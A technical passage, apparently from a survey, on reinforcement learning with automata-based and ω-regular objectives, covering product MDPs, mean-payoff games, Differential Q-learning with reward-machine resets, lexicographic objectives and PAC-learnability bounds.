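where g is the best long-run average and h(x) measures the advantage of starting in x. Here g is 1/4, and the four values of h are 0, 1/2, 3/4 and −1/4. A single g is enough because the robot can reach the same average from every state. In other environments, g may depend on the state.

Kazemi and colleagues note that linear programming solves both problems in polynomial time. Each has a deterministic optimal policy that depends only on the current product state, so the only memory the policy needs in the environment is the automaton's state. These results apply to expected scores. Utilities that jump at a threshold require a categorizer in the product, and maximizing the probability of hitting an exact target may require infinite memory.

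### Why a nondeterministic automaton does not fit into the product

In a product with a nondeterministic automaton, the agent must choose the automaton's transitions as the history unfolds. Suppose a fair coin, tossed after the first step, determines which of two wards the robot serves from then on. The two-ward automaton reads the complete history, so it always scores 1. In the product, the agent must choose which ward to count before the toss, so its expected score is 1/2.

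*Quantitative Automata under Probabilistic Semantics* points out that evaluating such an automaton on random histories therefore differs from solving an MDP. Algorithms can approximate the expected value of a limit-average automaton on these histories but cannot always compute it exactly.

An equivalent deterministic or history-deterministic automaton avoids the problem. For ω-regular requirements in finite MDPs, a weaker condition is enough. Kazemi and colleagues use Büchi automata that are "good for MDPs", which means that the highest probability of acceptance in the product always equals the highest probability of satisfying the requirement. Every ω-regular requirement has such an automaton.

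The Büchi version of the automaton for "idle only finitely often" is an example, although it is not history-deterministic. If the robot idles only finitely often in a finite MDP, then with probability 1 it reaches a set of states that it can stay in forever without idling. The robot can therefore wait until it enters such a set before it moves the automaton to "committed".

An automaton can also choose its transitions at random, as in *Probabilistic Weighted Automata* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009). In one version of the model, a history's value is the highest value that its runs reach with positive probability. For "idle only finitely often", the automaton can move from "waiting" to "committed" with probability 1/2 at each step. Every satisfying history then has the value 1, but the chance of a successful run halves with each step before the last idle one. An agent rewarded according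 to one random run would therefore rarely receive any reward for good behaviour that started late.

### Playing against an adversary

In some settings, an opponent rather than chance determines what happens next. Bansal gives the example of a robot that patrols a grid and must avoid another moving robot and keep its battery from running out. The usual model is a graph on which two players move a token along weighted edges. Each position belongs to one player, who chooses the next edge. One player maximises the score and the other minimises it. The score is the limit average in a mean-payoff game and the discounted sum in a discounted game.

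Suppose a robot at a junction can either patrol the hall and return to the junction for a reward of 1, or enter a corridor for a reward of 3. In the corridor, an opponent either releases the robot for a reward of 0 or holds it there for another step for a reward of 0.5. In the mean-payoff game, the robot should patrol the hall forever, because the opponent would otherwise hold it in the corridor at an average of 0.5. In the discounted game, the immediate reward of 3 makes the corridor better whenever the discount factor λ is below 0.8.

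In both discounted and mean-payoff games, each player has an optimal memoryless strategy, which always makes the same move from the same position. Shapley proved this for discounted games in 1953, and Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski proved it for mean-payoff games in 1979. Deciding whether the first player can guarantee a given score is therefore in NP ∩ coNP. A memoryless strategy for the first player proves a positive answer, because fixing that player's moves leaves only the opponent's choices to check. For mean-payoff games, Karp's algorithm, with the signs of the weights reversed, then finds the opponent's best cycle. Likewise, a memoryless strategy for the opponent proves a negative answer.

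Zwick and Paterson gave a pseudo-polynomial algorithm for mean-payoff games in 1996, but whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists has been open for decades. Discounted games are easier for a fixed discount factor λ, because value iteration then needs only polynomially many rounds. The number of rounds grows without limit as λ approaches 1. Either kind of game can encode a specification through the same product construction, which includes the automaton's state in each position.

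### Discounting and averaging in continuing tasks

When the transition probabilities are unknown, the agent has to learn from experience, and a reward machine can make this faster. Corazza and colleagues describe a version of Q-learning in which each environment step updates the estimates for every machine state. When the robot returns from the ward, for example, it learns about both (ward, loaded) and (ward, empty), because the machine specifies what each would have earned. These updates are equivalent to ordinary Q-learning in the product. They also work for noisy rewards, because only the expected rewards affect which policy is optimal.

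Kazemi and colleagues also give practical reasons against discounting in continuing tasks. Discounting approximates a long-run average only when λ is close to 1, and convergence is slow there. Each round of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most λ, which guarantees that the error halves within 7 rounds at λ = 0.9 and within 693 rounds at λ = 0.999. The required λ also depends on the unknown environment, just as it depended on the length of the delay in the late-starter example.

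Discounting poses a further difficulty when the state space is too large for a table and the agent must use a neural network or another approximation. One policy may then have a higher discounted value than another from some states and a lower one from others. Kazemi and colleagues cite 2019 work by Naik and others arguing that discounting does not give a proper optimisation problem in this case.

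Learning to optimize an average requires assumptions about the structure of the environment. If one wrong step can trap the agent in part of the environment, it may never discover in a single run what rewards are available elsewhere. Algorithms that learn without a model therefore usually assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. All states then have the same optimal average.

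Kazemi and colleagues use an algorithm called Differential Q-learning, which keeps an estimate r̄ of the optimal average and a table Q of relative values. After taking action a in state x, receiving reward r and arriving in x′, it computes the error

δ = r − r̄ + max over b of Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a).

It then adds αδ to Q(x, a) and ηαδ to r̄, where α is a step size that decreases over time and η is a positive constant. In the parcel example, r̄ should approach 1/4. The convergence proof requires that the MDP is communicating, that the equation for the relative values has a unique solution up to a constant, and that the algorithm keeps updating all state-action pairs forever at comparable rates.

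### Specifications that tolerate any beginning

A product can fail to be communicating even if the environment is. This happens, for example, with the requirement that, from some point on, either every step is a delivery or no step is. Its automaton commits to one of the two options and can never switch, although the robot could still change its behaviour.

Kazemi and colleagues solve this problem for absolute liveness specifications. These are specifications that at least one history satisfies, and that a satisfying history still satisfies after any finite prefix is added to it. Examples are "deliver at least once", "deliver infinitely often" and "idle only finitely often". "Never enter the laboratory" is not an absolute liveness specification because an added prefix can violate it. The weaker "from some point on, never enter the laboratory" qualifies, but it allows earlier violations.

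The translation turns a good-for-MDPs Büchi automaton into a reward machine. Each accepting transition gives a reward of 1, and all other ordinary transitions give 0. The agent can also reset the machine to its initial state at any time for a negative reward c. These resets make the product communicating, because from any product state the agent can return to the environment's initial state, reset the machine and then go to any other reachable product state.

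The penalty c must be large enough to discourage endless resetting. A policy that resets in a fraction p of its steps averages at most pc + (1 − p). If it resets once every 100 steps, for example, any c below −99 makes its average negative. A policy that eventually stops resetting averages at least 0. Only finitely many deterministic policies depend on the product state alone, so a single low enough c rules out all those that keep resetting.

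The best remaining policy has the same average wherever it settles. If this average is positive, the policy keeps taking accepting transitions after its last reset. The history from that point on satisfies the specification, and for absolute liveness the earlier steps do not matter, so the policy succeeds with probability 1. If the average is 0, no policy succeeds with positive probability. Differential Q-learning therefore converges to a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification, provided c is low enough.

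The guarantee does not extend to policies with unlimited memory. Suppose the specification is "idle only finitely often". A robot could deliver once and reset, deliver twice and reset, and so on. Because the resets become rarer and rarer, its average is the same as that of a robot that delivers forever, but it resets the reward machine infinitely often and can idle during each reset cycle.

 If it idles once before each reset, it violates the specification without lowering its average.

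Like the critical discount factor, the right value of c depends on the unknown environment, so tuning still involves some guesswork. Kazemi and colleagues extend the result to weakly communicating MDPs, which may also have states that the agent eventually leaves for good. The specification must then be unaffected by removing prefixes as well as adding them, which allows "deliver infinitely often" but excludes "deliver at least once".

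### A specification first and a mean payoff second

A designer may give the robot a lexicographic objective, which is to maximise average reward among the policies that satisfy a specification with the highest probability. Suppose the robot earns 1 per step at the ward, must visit a charger infinitely often, and loses two steps on each visit. With k rewarded steps between visits, it averages k/(k + 2). An average of 0.99 requires k = 198, and no fixed k gives an average of 1. A robot that keeps increasing k averages 1, but it needs infinite memory.

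Kazemi and colleagues approximate this objective with a reward machine that has one extra bit. While the bit is 0, the agent receives the external reward, and at each step the bit switches to 1 with a small probability β. While the bit is 1, every reward is lower than the worst external reward. The bit switches back to 0 when the agent takes an accepting transition. The agent can also reset the automaton or the bit, at a large penalty.

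For every ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough, the optimal product policies satisfy the specification with the highest possible probability and achieve an average within ε of the lexicographic optimum. These policies need only finite memory. If the agent shrinks β towards 0 while following such a policy, it reaches the optimum exactly, but this requires unbounded memory.

### How the average-reward method performed

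Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two earlier translations into discounted rewards, by Hahn and colleagues (2019) and Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), both with Q-learning. In the first test, no method could restart the environment. For each method and benchmark, they sampled 200 combinations of learning parameters and trained for 10 million steps with each. On many benchmarks, the earlier methods failed with every combination. The average-reward method found an optimal policy on every benchmark with at least some combinations.

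In the second test, the earlier methods could restart the environment periodically, while the new method still could not. The researchers tuned all parameters by hand. These are five of the ten benchmarks, with training times in seconds averaged over five runs:

| Benchmark | Product states | Average reward | Hahn and colleagues | Bozkurt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozenSmall | 64 | 0.99 | 20.23 | 9.88 |
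| grid5x5 | 100 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 1.02 |
| adverse | 507 | 8.51 | 7.09 | 12.56 |
| doublegrid | 5,183 | 16.43 | 3.45 | 3.09 |
| busyRingMC4 | 15,426 | 6.08 | 3.94 | 2.33 |

The new method was the fastest on three of the ten benchmarks and tied on one. It was slower than both earlier methods on the two largest products. Most benchmarks worked with a reset reward of −1, but "adverse" needed −150.

On seven lexicographic tasks, the learned policies satisfied the specification with probability 1. Their average rewards were within 0.004 of the optimum on five tasks, 0.999 against an optimum of 1 on another, and −0.100 against an optimum of 0 on a task with vessels. All these experiments used tables of values, so they do not test the claim that averages work better with neural networks. Kazemi and colleagues leave function approximation to future work.

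### Translating every ω-regular goal into an average

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) translates all ω-regular goals, including safety, into long-run average rewards in any finite MDP. It shows that these rewards must depend on the history. Suppose a car should visit a petrol station exactly once and can otherwise stay where it is. A car that visits once and then stays put forever has the same long-run average as one that never visits, because both eventually repeat the same transition. No Markovian reward can therefore make only the first car optimal. A reward machine can do this by counting visits and giving 1 per step after exactly one visit and 0 otherwise.

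For the general translation, suppose first the designer knows which transitions are possible, though not their probabilities. The product with a deterministic automaton then contains accepting end components, which are sets of states and actions where the agent can stay forever and satisfy the goal. Giving a reward of 1 throughout such a set does not guarantee that the agent satisfies the goal. For example, if the robot must visit the ward infinitely often, the set may include both the depot and the ward, and the robot could earn full reward by staying at the depot.

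Le and colleagues therefore prescribe a single action for each state, so that following these actions visits every state in a chosen accepting set again and again. The machine gives 1 per step while the agent follows the prescription and 0 forever after any deviation. Two facts then make the translation correct:

- No policy's average reward exceeds its probability of satisfying the goal.
- For every policy, another policy has an average reward at least as high as the first policy's probability of satisfying the goal.

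The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of success, and any policy whose average reward is within ε of the maximum also has a success probability within ε of the maximum. Unlike the penalty c, these rewards do not depend on the transition probabilities.

If the possible transitions are unknown, the machine also records the ones observed so far and updates the prescription whenever a new one is discovered. An agent that deviates from the prescription then loses its rewards only until it discovers a new transition. This machine can be exponentially large, and it must read the environment's transitions, not just their labels.

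The translation does not contradict the earlier result that no limit-average automaton separates "deliver infinitely often" from its violation by a margin. That result covers all histories, including those in which deliveries become ever rarer. The translation only has to ensure that, in one finite environment, policies with the best average also have the highest probability of success.

To learn such averages, Le and colleagues solve a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the permitted error is 1/k and the permitted failure probability is 1/k². The failure probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail. Once the discount factor is close enough to 1 and the error is small enough, every successful round returns a policy with the best average. The agent therefore learns an optimal policy in the limit, even if the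 product is not communicating, but it cannot tell when it has done so.

### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning gives a stronger guarantee. The user chooses ε and δ, and the algorithm must return a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions.

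*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) shows that an objective is PAC-learnable if, for every ε, some fixed number of initial steps determines the score to within ε. The agent can then treat the task as one of fixed length. Discounted reward machines meet this condition because later steps have less and less effect on the score. The same reasoning covers nondeterministic discounted-sum automata, because the condition concerns only the score of a history, not how the automaton computes it. In this paper's definition of PAC-learnable, the number of samples must be finite but need not be polynomial.

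Limit averages fail this condition and are not PAC-learnable. For example, a robot that should stay in its current room may have two actions, one that always keeps it there and one that moves it out with probability p. If p is 0.001, there is a 37 per cent chance that the robot never leaves in 1,000 trials of the second action. However many samples the algorithm fixes in advance, the two actions will probably look identical if p is small enough.

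*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that no PAC algorithm exists for safety specifications. Limit averages can encode these specifications, so no PAC algorithm exists for limit averages either. Assuming a communicating environment does not help. Suppose a risky action makes a robot leave a room with probability p per step, and the robot returns with the same probability. The environment is then communicating, but the risky action averages 1/2 instead of 1 however small p is.

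*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) shows that an algorithm can learn a policy for a specification in linear temporal logic (LTL), a common language for ω-regular goals, from polynomially many samples if a fixed number of initial steps always settles whether the specification is satisfied. For any other LTL specification, polynomially many samples are not enough, even if the learner can sample any action in any state.

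Guarantees become possible again with one more piece of information, the ε-recurrence time T, which Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) use in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*. For a fixed policy, the recurrence time is the number of steps the agent needs to visit every state in some group it cannot leave twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. For an MDP, T is the largest such number over all policies that always take the same action in the same state. In the two-room example, T grows as p shrinks.

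The algorithm assumes that any action it has tried fewer than k times is certain to lead to success. It repeatedly computes the best policy under this assumption, follows it for T steps and updates its estimates. The agent therefore explores until it has tried all the relevant actions often enough. The returned policy is within 6ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of samples grows roughly as |S|³|A|T³/ε⁴.

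These bounds are loose in practice. In a grid task with 12 product states, four actions, T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula for k requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state even to guarantee a policy within 0.3 of the optimum. But training took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal.

An agent that does not know T can bound it using the smallest positive transition probability, which is 0.2 in this task. This gives a bound of about 22 billion steps instead of 19.
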